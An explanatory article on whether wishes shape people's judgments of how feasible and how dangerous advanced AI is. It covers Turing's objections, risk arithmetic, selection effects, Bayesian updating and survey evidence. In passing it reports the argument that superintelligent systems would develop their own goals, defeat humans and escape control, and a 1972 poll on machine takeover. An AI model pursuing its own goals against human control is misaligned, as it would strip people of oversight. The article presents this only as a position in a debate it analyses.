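# Motivated reasoning in judgments of AI feasibility and AI danger

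## The two judgments and the suspicion of motive

People who argue about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) judge both its feasibility (whether anyone can build it, and by when) and its danger (how much harm it would do). The two judgments often go together, and people on every side like to attribute the other side's judgments to its wishes. They are alleging motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion influences a person's thinking alongside the wish to be accurate. This is a hypothesis about how people think, and it could be true of sceptics, enthusiasts, the worried, everybody or nobody.

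Alan Turing alleged motivated reasoning about machine intelligence before the field of AI had a name. Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He then went through the objections he expected, including one he called "Heads in the Sand", which holds that the consequences of machines thinking "would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot. Turing remarked that people seldom put this so openly, but that it "affects most of us who think about it at all". He thought people want to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably that they are necessarily superior, because then nothing can take their place. He expected this feeling to be especially strong in intellectuals, who value the power of thinking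 more than other people do and base their belief in human superiority on it.

Turing thought the objection too weak to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate," he wrote, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls. He also doubted that people who held the objection would care about any criteria for machine thought, so a machine's success at the imitation game would presumably not change their minds.

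A year later, in the BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said again that many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea". He thought their dislike was understandable. A machine that could think might think better than we do, and even if people could still turn off the power, the species would feel greatly humbled. He said that this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Speakers on the subject customarily reassured their audiences that there were things no machine could do, such as write good English or smoke a pipe, but Turing said he could offer no such comfort. He felt the dread and took the danger seriously, yet still thought the machine feasible.

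Turing gave no evidence for his diagnosis, and elsewhere in the 1950 paper he explained much of the disbelief without appealing to motive. People have seen thousands of machines, he wrote, most of them ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose, and they naturally conclude that all machines have to be like that. An observer could not have told whether a professor who scoffed at thinking machines in 1950 was protecting his pride or generalising from the machines he had seen.

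### Separating feasibility from danger

A feasibility judgment is a belief about whether, or by when, anyone can achieve a given AI capability. Turing made an unusually precise one, with a capability, a date and a threshold. He believed that in about fifty years people would program computers to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly. Most feasibility judgments are vaguer. A forecast of the date is called a timeline, and forecasters often give it as the year by which they think the capability is 50% likely. The capability is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

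Whether AGI is possible, when it will arrive and what method will produce it are separate questions, and people who sound alike can disagree on them. Morris (2026), in *VET*, contrasts two kinds of critic. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, thinks the current method of training large neural networks with ever more data and computing power will never succeed, and recommends systems that encode knowledge and logic explicitly. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the idea that any computational system can possess intelligence. Marcus can therefore consistently expect AGI from a different method, whereas Bender and Hanna's position rules it out under any method. A poll that asked only whether today's methods will lead to AGI would get the same answer from all three.

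Danger needs splitting too. Conditional risk is the probability of great harm if someone builds advanced AI. Unconditional risk is the probability of great harm from AI by some date, which already includes the chance that nobody builds it by then. Leaving aside harm from weaker systems, the two are related like this:

*unconditional risk by 2050 = probability that someone builds advanced AI by 2050 × probability of great harm by 2050 if someone does*

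Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of advanced AI by 2050 at 20% and the conditional risk at 40%, while a second puts them at 80% and 10%. Both arrive at an unconditional risk of 8%, but the first thinks the technology is four times as dangerous as the second does. A survey that collected only the unconditional figure would show them in agreement.

People debating AI in public mostly ignore the distinction. The number they cite most is "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Morris reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has at various times given 10%, 20% and 50%, and that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's figure is close to 100%. She does not say whether any of these figures is conditional or by what date the catastrophe would happen, so Hinton may have changed his mind or may have been answering different questions.

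### What motivated reasoning means

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) is the account of motivated reasoning that later researchers most often start from. Ziva Kunda, a psychologist at Princeton, defined a motive as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguished two kinds. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Both goals work by influencing which beliefs people call to mind and which rules they apply. An accuracy goal leads people to use those that seem most appropriate, and a directional goal leads them to use those most likely to yield the conclusion they want.

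People cannot believe whatever they please. Kunda proposed that they try to build a justification "that would persuade a dispassionate observer", and draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. In her example, a student who wants to believe she will succeed academically remembers past successes more readily than failures, perhaps works out a theory of why her personality suits her to study, and feels that she has been fair. She does not notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

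The limit on motivated reasoning must be tighter for some subjects than for others. A student with failing grades will have trouble believing they are doing well. Somebody who wants AGI to be near, or far, or safe can choose from decades of mixed evidence with no agreed way of weighing it, so the limit is probably loose here.

Kunda's review also describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to have to justify their views reasoned more carefully, but only if he told them so before they saw the evidence. Someone who has held an AI timeline for ten years before first having to defend it is presumably in the same position as the people he told afterwards, so asking for a justification at that point may not correct motivated reasoning.

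In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every experiment said to show motivated reasoning could also be explained by people's prior beliefs, which made the flattering conclusions seem more plausible to them. Some theorists decided that experiments could not settle the matter. Kunda responded by looking for the mechanism behind motivated reasoning. The difficulty she was addressing also arises with Turing's professor and with nearly every piece of evidence about AI.

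### Which way the influence could run

Turing described how dread of thinking machines makes people judge them less feasible. Hope makes people judge them more feasible, and psychologists call both effects wishful thinking. But dread might also make thinking machines seem more feasible. People sometimes judge an outcome more likely because it would be very bad, which is called the severity effect, so someone preoccupied with a machine takeover might come to think the machines are nearly here.

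The influence can also start from the feasibility judgment. A person who becomes convinced that AI is coming may make peace with it and stop seeing it as dangerous. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested the general idea in two studies. Before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans, varied how likely each candidate's victory appeared, and asked how desirable it would be. They also had 203 students rate a tuition change, up or down, large or small, at different levels of likelihood. People with a lot at stake rated even unwelcome outcomes as more desirable when they seemed more likely, but people with little at stake did not show this effect. Kristin Laurin, in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, found that people's views of an expected change improve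 further when it takes effect, for example when San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles came in.

A tuition increase is very different from AI, and Kay and colleagues measured judgments of desirability, not of the probability of harm. They also cite an opposing proposal, that people dread a bad event more as it becomes more likely. Still, Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* applies the idea that people make peace with likely events to AI, though it does not measure the effect. Kulveit argues that because thinking about AI progress and its risks is painful, there will be a ready audience for ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable.

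Finally, political views can motivate either judgment. Someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to deny the danger that would justify it. Psychologists call this solution aversion. The same person could reject the case for regulation equally well by denying that powerful AI is feasible.

Each direction predicts something about whether people who think AI is near also assign it a high conditional risk:

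| Direction of influence | Predicted link between "AI is near" and "AI is dangerous" |
|---|---|
| Dread lowers judged feasibility | Negative |
| Hope raises judged feasibility | Negative |
| Belief that AI is coming lowers judged danger | Negative |
| Dread raises judged feasibility | Positive |
| Dislike of regulation lowers judged danger | None by itself; positive if it lowers judged feasibility too |

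A negative correlation in a survey would therefore be consistent with at least three explanations. Kay and colleagues made this complaint about older research, in which ratings of likelihood and desirability had correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5. A correlation alone cannot show whether people's desires shape their expectations or the reverse. A survey that found no correlation would not rule out motivated reasoning either, because dread could lengthen some people's timelines and shorten others'.

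### Four combinations of view

All four combinations of the two judgments have defenders. In June 2026, Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published her VET framework for sorting what people say about AI. The letters stand for valence (how good or bad AI is), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast the technology, its adoption and its effects will move). Because views on effectiveness and trajectory mostly go together, she draws them as one axis and valence as the other, and finds a familiar narrative in each quadrant.

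Morris calls the view that AI is coming soon and is dangerous "Doom". Yudkowsky holds this view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent systems would develop their own goals, would be able to defeat humans in pursuing them, and would be too complex to control. "Hype" is the view that AI is coming soon and is good. One of Morris's examples is the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who wrote an essay called "A Roadmap to AI Utopia".

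Normalcy is the nearest fit for the combination "far off and harmless." Morris illustrates it with the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AGI is a well-defined goal. They compare AI to electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to reach most people. "Harmless" is too strong a word for their view, and Morris describes the Normalcy view of AI's merits as neutral to positive.

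Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* represents the remaining combination, overhyped yet harmful now, which Morris calls Denial. She finds a tension in it, since its holders say both that AI does not work and that people may adopt it too quickly. The tension is weaker than it looks, because a system that works badly does harm when it decides who gets a benefit or replaces a worker who did the job better. The Denial view does show that a person can rate AI as very harmful without assigning any risk to advanced AI. A questionnaire that asks only "how dangerous is AI?" will group Bender with Yudkowsky, although they disagree about nearly everything else.

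Morris's examples show that some people hold each view, but she gives no counts, so they don't show how common each one is. Her labels also imply criticism, since she thinks all four narratives exaggerate something. And some people fit in two quarters at once. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are among her examples of Hype, but both also signed the 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A person can coherently expect enormous benefits and fear a catastrophe, but a single scale from bad to good can't represent that combination.

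So there is no obvious starting assumption about whether the two judgments move together. The answer depends on whether "danger" means conditional risk, unconditional risk or the faults of present systems, and on how many people of each kind are in the sample.

### Motive and truth

Evidence that someone had engaged in motivated reasoning would not show that their conclusion was wrong. To think it did would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. On Kunda's account, motivated reasoners look for justifications that would satisfy a neutral observer, and sometimes good ones exist.

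Turing mostly avoided the fallacy. He could dismiss the "Heads in the Sand" objection because the wish is itself the argument. The objection concludes that thinking machines are impossible from the premise that they would be dreadful, which is a bad inference whoever makes it. He suspected that the same feeling helped make the theological objection popular, which holds that God gives souls only to humans. He still answered it on theological grounds, replying that God's creatures are in no position to say that God could not give a soul to an elephant or a machine.

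Wapniarski and Łupkowski (2024), in *Rational or emotional?*, are less careful. They read the 2016 to 2018 debate about self-driving cars, much of it about whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash, as an extended version of Turing's objection. They argue that the debate was fundamentally emotional, and therefore could not be resolved or support larger philosophical conclusions. Part of their evidence is that philosophers never settled it, but philosophers also fail to settle many questions that upset no one. Most people in the debate also granted that the cars would work, which is what Turing's objector denies.

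Either side can also easily explain the other's view by motive. A reader commenting on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* warned that such accounts can become ad hominem attacks, and noted that the economist Tyler Cowen has explained fear of AI in a similar way, saying that part of its appeal is the feeling of holding a momentous secret. The reader doubted that either account gave the main cause of most thoughtful people's views, and saw no reason to find one more convincing than the other except a prior opinion about who was right. Kulveit replied that the philosophy is so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, which lets them first settle on a conclusion for other reasons. That may well be true, but it applies to Kulveit's allies as well as opponents, and Kulveit conceded having somewhat overlapping concerns about the ideas that circulate among people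 who expect doom.

Motive matters when people have to take a forecaster's word. Hardly anyone can check the case for a 2035 timeline step by step, so most readers rely on the forecaster and have good reason to care whether the forecaster would have said 2035 regardless of the evidence. Proof of a motive should lower their trust in a number given without reasoning. If the forecaster has published the reasoning, critics still have to find a mistake in it to show that it is wrong.

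## How the judgments can be linked without any motive

Judgments of AI's feasibility and its danger could be quite strongly linked even among people who had no wishes about AI, so anyone who wants to explain the link by motive first needs to know how strong it would be among such people. Part of the link is arithmetic, and part follows from reasonable beliefs about how AI will develop. Researchers can also create a link by accident, through whom they survey and how they word the questions.

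### The arithmetic of unconditional risk

Take two people who agree about the danger, both putting the conditional risk at 20%. One gives advanced AI a 90% chance of existing by 2100, and the other gives it 30%. Multiplying gives their unconditional risks:

*90% × 20% = 18%*

*30% × 20% = 6%*

The two disagree only about feasibility, but in a survey that asked only for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, one would look three times as worried as the other. A critic who saw only those answers might speculate about what the more worried one gains from worrying.

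The same thing happens in a large group whose members disagree about both matters. Suppose half the members give advanced AI a 90% chance and half give it 30%. Suppose also that half of each camp put the conditional risk at 30% and half put it at 10%, so the two views are unrelated. Multiplying the two estimates gives unconditional risks of 27%, 9%, 9% and 3%. Feasibility and unconditional risk then correlate at 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That correlation is large by the standards of survey research, and it comes entirely from the multiplication. Any interpretation of a survey correlation involving unconditional risk has to take this effect into account.

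A researcher might try to undo the multiplication by dividing each person's unconditional risk by their probability of advanced AI. This works only if people multiplied to get their answer, and many probably didn't. Someone asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe may just write down "about 10%". If our two forecasters both did so, the division would give conditional risks of 11% for the one who thinks AI likely and 33% for the one who doesn't. The researcher would conclude that people who doubt AI's feasibility think it especially dangerous, even though the division created the whole pattern. Asking for conditional risk directly is safer.

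Published estimates often mix conditional and unconditional risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, lists two figures for existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, in the same table. One is 18%, the average answer in a 2014 expert survey about what would follow from machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The other is the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for the twenty-first century. Only the experts' figure assumes that such machines exist. If Ord had given such AI only a 50% chance this century, his 10% would imply a conditional risk of 20%, slightly above the experts' figure. McAleese notes that Ord's estimate seems reasonable assuming superintelligence is very likely to arrive this century, but a reader who looked only at the table would think Ord was less worried than the experts.

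### Less time to prepare

A belief about timing can link feasibility to conditional risk. People who expect AI soon may think it more dangerous simply because they think nobody will be ready. Multiplying by the probability that AI is feasible cannot produce this link, because conditional risk already assumes that the AI exists.

McAleese built a simple model of this. It concerns superintelligence, AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, and alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue goals that are good for people. McAleese began by asking how likely a catastrophe would be if superintelligence arrived immediately, in 2022. With no alignment work at all, the answer might be 90% or more. Ord's 10% assumed that humanity would make a serious effort first. Some work had been done by 2022, but not much, so McAleese settled on 50%. The next step was to estimate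 how fast research would bring the risk down, and McAleese chose about one percentage point a year, which amounts to saying that alignment would take about 50 years to solve:

*conditional risk = 50% − 1% × (year of arrival − 2022)*

By this formula, someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 should put the conditional risk at 37%, and someone who expects it in 2065 should put the risk at 7%. The two could agree about every fact of alignment research and every step of the model, and disagree only about the date. A survey of such people would still show a strong link between short timelines and high conditional risk.

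McAleese calls these numbers very uncertain, and the straight line is also a guess. If researchers solve the easy problems first, the risk will fall quickly and then level off. If more researchers join, or if their experiments become more relevant as the final system's design becomes clearer, the risk will fall faster later. Neither the exact numbers nor the shape of the decline matters much here, because anyone who believes that more time means less risk will estimate a higher conditional risk if they expect a shorter timeline.

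Some people believe the reverse, that a late arrival is more dangerous than an early one, and they too have respectable reasons. McAleese describes a possible hardware overhang, in which computers become so cheap and powerful that many groups can afford to build superintelligence once anyone knows how. More groups would mean more racing, and the poorer ones might have no safety team. Among people who worried mainly about this, those with shorter timelines would give lower estimates of conditional risk, which is also the pattern expected from wishful thinking.

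Believing that AI will be safe can make someone want it sooner. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined risk this century from engineered pandemics and other dangerous new technologies at about 8%, close to the 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from those technologies, so someone who expected alignment to go well would have a reason to want it early. An observer would find that this person wants AI soon and also thinks it is safe, but the wish can't explain the belief in safety because it came from that belief.

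A survey could test the time-to-prepare explanation by fixing the date. Researchers would ask everyone how great the risk would be if superintelligence arrived in 2035, and again if it arrived in 2065. If people with short timelines are more worried only because they expect less preparation, the link between timelines and worry should disappear when everyone answers for the same year.

### Shared premises and shared sources

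A single premise can support both judgments. People who think of intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals, which a machine could have in any amount, will probably find AGI feasible, because on this view brains aren't special. They will probably also find it dangerous, because a machine with enough of this ability could outmanoeuvre people who got in its way. Someone who thinks, like Bender and Hanna, that no computation amounts to intelligence will find AGI infeasible and see no reason to fear a machine outwitting humanity. In a survey of both groups, judgments of feasibility and conditional risk will be positively correlated, even if they are unrelated among people who share the same view of intelligence.

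Other premises would make the correlation negative. A person might think that intelligence comes mostly from absorbing what humans have written. AGI would then look near, because there is a great deal of text to train on, and it might also look fairly safe, because a system that learned from people could pick up their norms along with their knowledge. Whether or not this argument is correct, someone could accept it without caring how things turn out.

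A motive could still have influenced the person earlier, when they adopted the premise. Turing suspected that intellectuals believe humans are necessarily superior because they would like it to be true. If he was right, a professor could reason faultlessly from that premise to the conclusion that thinking machines are impossible, and a researcher who checked whether the conclusion followed from the premise would find no error.

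Trust can link the two judgments in much the same way. Most people can't assess the evidence on timelines or alignment themselves, so they rely on writers who seem knowledgeable, and the same writers tend to cover both subjects. Readers who trust Yudkowsky will come away thinking that AI is coming and will be lethal, while those who trust Narayanan and Kapoor will come away with slower timelines and less alarm. Readers in both groups may have chosen their writers for sensible reasons and believed both claims.

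A survey may also contain fewer independent opinions than respondents. If 400 people answer, each repeating one of four well-known authors, the survey has closer to four data points. A correlation across four authors could easily be a coincidence, but a test that treated the 400 answers as independent would find it statistically significant. Researchers could ask respondents which authors they rely on, then check whether the two judgments are still correlated among readers of the same author.

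### Habits of answering

Some people answer every question with high numbers. Such a person might say 70% for AGI by 2050 and 40% for catastrophe if it comes, while a more cautious respondent with similar opinions says 40% and 10%. This habit makes the two answers correlate across respondents. If it accounts for a quarter of the variation in each answer, and the answers are otherwise unrelated, the correlation will be 0.25.

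The wording of the question can reverse the sign of the correlation between the two judgments. If a survey asks how many years away AGI is, instead of how probable it is by some date, people who tend to give large numbers will say, for example, that it is 40 years away and that the risk is 40%. They will appear to think AI both distant and dangerous, while people who tend to give small numbers will appear to think it close and harmless. A researcher could mistake this pattern for an effect of hope or dread, when it comes from people's tendency to give large or small numbers.

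Researchers can check for a habit of giving high probabilities by asking questions unrelated to AI. If the people who give high probabilities to AGI and to AI catastrophe also give high probabilities to a large earthquake and to a cure for baldness, the habit probably explains some of the link.

### Who ends up in the sample

A selection effect is a pattern produced by who enters a group or answers a survey, and it can make two unrelated judgments look closely related. Imagine 900 people who have considered working on AI safety. Each has two scores from 1 to 3, one for how soon they expect advanced AI and one for how dangerous they think it would be, with 3 meaning very soon or very dangerous. Each of the nine possible combinations has 100 people, so the scores are unrelated. Suppose a person joins the field if their scores add up to at least 4. Someone who expects AI very soon will join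 even if only slightly worried, while someone who thinks it is far off will join only if very worried.

| How soon they expect AI | Average danger score, everyone | Danger scores of those who join | Average danger score, those who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (far off) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 (very soon) | 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 |

Among the 600 who join, the correlation between expecting AI soon and thinking it dangerous is −0.5. It would be zero if the people who think AI both distant and harmless also joined, but they have no reason to take the job. The correlation therefore appears without anyone changing their mind or reasoning badly.

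The correlation depends on the rule for joining. If people joined the field only when both scores were at least 2, the scores would be unrelated inside it, as they are outside it. A different rule could make the correlation positive. Suppose people join a company building AI only if their score for how soon they expect it is at least as high as their score for danger, so that worry does not outweigh excitement. If the company drew its staff from the same 900 people, the correlation among them would be +0.5. A researcher who surveyed the safety field and the company would get opposite results, and might attribute them to psychological differences between the two groups.

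These rules are invented, and nobody knows exactly how people sort themselves into real jobs. But some similar sorting must happen, because few people spend a career on a danger they consider both remote and small. Surveys add to the problem, since people with strong views about AI are presumably more willing to answer them. Researchers can reduce the problem by sampling from a population that nobody joined because of their opinions on AI, such as all the adults in a country.

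### Why unequal reactions to evidence do not prove motive

When a new AI system does something impressive, enthusiasts say that AGI is close, sceptics say that the test was flawed, and each side often takes the other's reaction as a sign of bias. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that intelligent people who care about the truth go on disagreeing largely because of the two tendencies in its title. Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. Unlike motivated reasoning, it doesn't require wanting the belief to be true, so a pessimist can favour evidence for a forecast they hate.

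Even without confirmation bias, people should react differently if they started from different beliefs. The standard for how a purely accuracy-seeking person changes their mind is Bayes' rule:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)*

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, asked Americans to judge how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each judgment, participants received a message reading TRUE or FALSE, which they knew had a two in three chance of being correct. Under Bayes' rule, a TRUE message should exactly double the odds that the statement is true. Someone who started at 20% should move to 33%, and someone who started at 80% should move to 89%. The two would still be 56 points apart after seeing the same evidence and applying the same rule.

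People with different prior beliefs may also reasonably disagree about whether the evidence is any good. Suppose an enthusiast thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2040, and a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance. Neither knows a certain forecaster, so both think he is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a bluffer who answers at random. The forecaster then announces that AGI will arrive by 2040. By Bayes' rule, the enthusiast should now be 62% confident that he is an expert, and the sceptic only 29%. The sceptic's doubts about the forecaster could look defensive to a listener. But the sceptic's probability of AGI by 2040 should rise by 23 percentage points, to 43%, while the enthusiast's should rise by only 12, to 92%.

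Tappin and colleagues describe a real case of the same kind, an experiment that Kunda published in 1987. Women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They rated the research more harshly than men did, or women who drank little coffee, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own chance of getting the disease. A researcher who had asked only about the quality of the research would have missed that increase. So a sceptic's scorn for an AI benchmark is poor evidence of how much the benchmark changed the sceptic's timeline.

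Many of the experiments cited as proof of motivated reasoning run into this difficulty. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs. In one, participants read about the same methods, but the conclusion is either welcome or unwelcome to their political side. In the other, they read the same information, but either their own side or the other side endorses it. Both designs are meant to change only the participants' motivation, but they change other things too. For example, one experimenter told some people that those who accept climate change score higher on a test of open-minded thinking, and told others that those who doubt it score higher. People on the left rated the test as more valid in the first case, and people on the right in the second. Pride could explain this result, but so could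 each side's prior beliefs about who is open-minded, because people have reason to doubt a test that contradicts what they already believe.

An obvious remedy is to measure prior beliefs and control for them. *Reasoning about climate change* treats this as a minimum. If a link between political identity and reasoning vanishes once researchers account for prior beliefs, the link is not positive evidence of political motivation. Its disappearance is not evidence against political motivation either, because politics may have shaped the prior beliefs. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) draw on earlier work by Andrew Little and consider motivated reasoning nearly impossible to detect by any design when a wish affects only a person's starting belief and the person then handles all new evidence correctly. That person will respond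 to any series of facts exactly as someone would who held the same starting belief for good reasons. This form of motivated reasoning is also less harmful in the long run, because people who keep receiving evidence and handling it correctly will eventually converge.

A recent experiment on AI agents gives an idea of how much prior beliefs alone can affect judgments. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents artificial datasets to analyse and changed only the labels. In the medical version, the agents had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer, and Yang labelled the exposure alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or simply X. Yang had checked beforehand which of these claims the agents found more plausible. Although the numbers were identical, the agents concluded that the exposure was harmful most often when it was called alcohol and least often when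 it was called a vaccine. The same pattern appeared with data on election fraud and military invasions. An AI agent has no obvious stake in whether alcohol causes throat cancer. Some agents also searched longer or chose different methods depending on the label, which Yang takes as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. But Yang uses that term for any analysis slanted towards a prior belief, which is closer to confirmation bias by the definition used here.

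### Changing the stakes and holding the evidence fixed

One way round the problem is to use a message that should not change anyone's opinion of its source. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) first asks participants for an answer that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message that the truth is higher, or that it is lower, and judge whether the message comes from a reliable source. Since they considered both equally likely, they have no reason to trust one message more than the other. If they put more trust in the message they would prefer to be true, their preference is affecting their judgment. The method also rules out ordinary confirmation bias, because neither message fits their beliefs better. An AI version could ask people for their median estimate of how next year's systems will score on some test, then tell them that a panel's true median forecast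 was higher or lower.

It also helps to study people whose wishes and expectations conflict. *The Heart Trumps the Head* did this with the 2016 American presidential election, when some people expected the candidate they disliked to win. It found that news influenced people more when they wanted it to be true, whether or not it matched their expectations. Similarly, many people who expect AGI soon would much rather it came late.

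The most direct test is to create the wish experimentally, by giving everybody the same evidence and randomly assigning who has a stake in which conclusion. Random assignment means the groups start with the same mixture of prior beliefs, trusted authors and answering habits, so if their conclusions then differ, the stake is the likely cause. Merola wrote in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree a test will succeed only if the experimenter manipulates people's motivations, but doubted that anyone had yet done it cleanly. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, used this kind of experimental approach with 4,000 American adults because surveys alone could not establish a cause.

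An experimenter might give everyone the same file of evidence on recent AI progress and randomly assign each person to argue that AGI is near or that it is far off. Participants would then give their private opinions, with a bonus for accuracy on questions that can be settled within a few months. Little and Nunnari's experiments suggest telling some people their side before they read the file and others only afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which people learn things does not affect their final beliefs, so if the assignment affects opinions more when people know it while reading, it must have influenced how they read. Little and Nunnari found such an effect among people assigned a side to argue, but not among people who merely learned which party backed a policy.

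The experimenter must make sure that the stake carries no information. Suppose half the participants read that the government plans to ban large AI systems, and the other half read that it plans a voluntary code. If the first group rated AI as less dangerous, that would suggest solution aversion. But a planned ban also suggests that officials think the danger is serious, which should raise the first group's ratings and could hide the effect. The experimenter could remove most of this problem by telling participants that a coin toss decided which hypothetical policy they would read about.

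A clean positive result would show that stakes can influence judgments about AI, but not how much of the link found in surveys comes from stakes. Finding no effect would be only weak evidence that stakes don't matter, because a small bonus or an afternoon's debate gives people much less at stake than a career or a fortune in company shares.

The arrival of a new capability is another kind of test. Once a system can plainly do something, everyone puts the probability of that capability at 100%, so the unconditional risk from it equals the conditional risk. Any link between the judgments that came only from multiplying probability by conditional risk should then disappear. If people's wishes affected only their starting beliefs, their disagreements should shrink as evidence accumulates. If their wishes also affect how they read the evidence, they could go on disagreeing. This test is less controlled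 than an experiment, because people learn about dangers at the same time and can dispute whether the capability has really arrived.

In the table below, a positive link means that people who think AI is nearer also judge it more dangerous. Each row describes what one influence would do alone, apart from the multiplication that always affects unconditional risk.

| Hypothesis | Link with unconditional risk | Link with conditional risk | Randomly changing the stakes, same evidence | After the capability arrives |
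|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | Positive | None | No effect | The link vanishes |
| Less time to prepare | Positive, stronger than arithmetic alone | Positive | No effect | People who expected a later arrival raise their conditional risk |
| Shared premise or trusted author | Usually positive | Positive or negative, depending on the premise or author | No effect | People who give up the premise or author revise both judgments |
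| Answering habits | Positive if all answers are probabilities | Positive if all answers are probabilities | No effect | The link continues for the next capability, and for unrelated questions |
| Selection | Depends on who joins | Negative if either judgment can be enough to make people join | No effect | The link changes as different people join, even if no member changes their mind |
| Wishful thinking | Weaker than arithmetic alone, or negative | Negative | Making AI more welcome raises judged feasibility; making it more dreaded lowers it | People who denied feasibility out of dread dispute the arrival or start denying the danger |
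| Severity effect | Positive, stronger than arithmetic alone | Positive | Making the outcome worse raises its judged probability | Conditional risk stays high among those who find the outcome most terrible |
| Making peace with what is coming | Weaker than arithmetic alone, or negative | Negative | Making AI seem inevitable lowers judged danger, mostly among people with a lot at stake | Judged danger falls without new evidence of safety |
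| Solution aversion | Positive | None, or positive if people also deny feasibility | A more disliked remedy lowers judged danger, feasibility or both | Opponents of the remedy rely more on denying the danger |

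## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

As early as 1972, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, polled 67 British and American computer scientists about both the feasibility and the danger of AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the most common estimate for when computers would show adult human intelligence was more than 50 years away. Asked about an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Michie published the two sets of answers separately, so readers can't tell whether the people who expected intelligent machines soonest were also the ones who feared them.

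Most later surveys also report only a typical date for advanced AI and a typical estimate of its risk for the whole group, so they don't show how the two are related among individual respondents.

### Fifty-nine safety leaders

In a February 2026 survey, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees before the event when they thought there would be a 50% chance of AGI. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to make their answers public, and the median answer was 2033. Attendees also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%.

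The correlation between the year and the risk was −0.25. The minus sign means that people who gave earlier years tended to give higher risks, so in this group "AI is near" went with "AI is dangerous". The relationship was weak. Differences in timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with 59 people the correlation is also quite uncertain. The usual way to find a 95% interval is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert back:

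*z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = −0.255*

*standard error = 1 ÷ √(59 − 3) = 0.134*

*z between −0.52 and 0.01, so r between −0.48 and 0.01*

The data are therefore compatible with a fairly strong link or with none. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 59 people as independent draws from a larger population. They were guests at the same event, and many presumably read the same writers.

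The survey's risk estimates are unconditional, so they depend partly on how likely each respondent thinks AGI is. They also cover every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war. Differences in how likely respondents think AGI is can't explain much of the variation in these estimates, though they would normally be the first explanation to check, because nobody in the group seems to doubt that AGI will arrive this century. The years by which respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving all fell between 2027 and 2045. Suppose the person with the earliest date thinks AGI is 99% likely by 2100, the person with the latest date thinks it 85% likely, and both put the risk at 30% if AGI arrives. Their unconditional risks would be 29.7% and 25.5%, a gap of about four percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 24 points in the group's answers.

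Less time to prepare explains the result much better. In McAleese's model, each year of delay lowers the conditional risk by one percentage point. The middle half of the group gave years between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years. If everyone followed this model and disagreed about other things at random, the correlation would be about −1 × 4 ÷ 24, or −0.17. That is well inside the interval, so the survey gives no reason to suspect motivated reasoning.

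Wishful thinking predicts the opposite of what the survey found, so if it affected the answers, something else outweighed it. The severity effect predicts the direction of the result, but the survey can't distinguish that effect from a sensible worry about deadlines.

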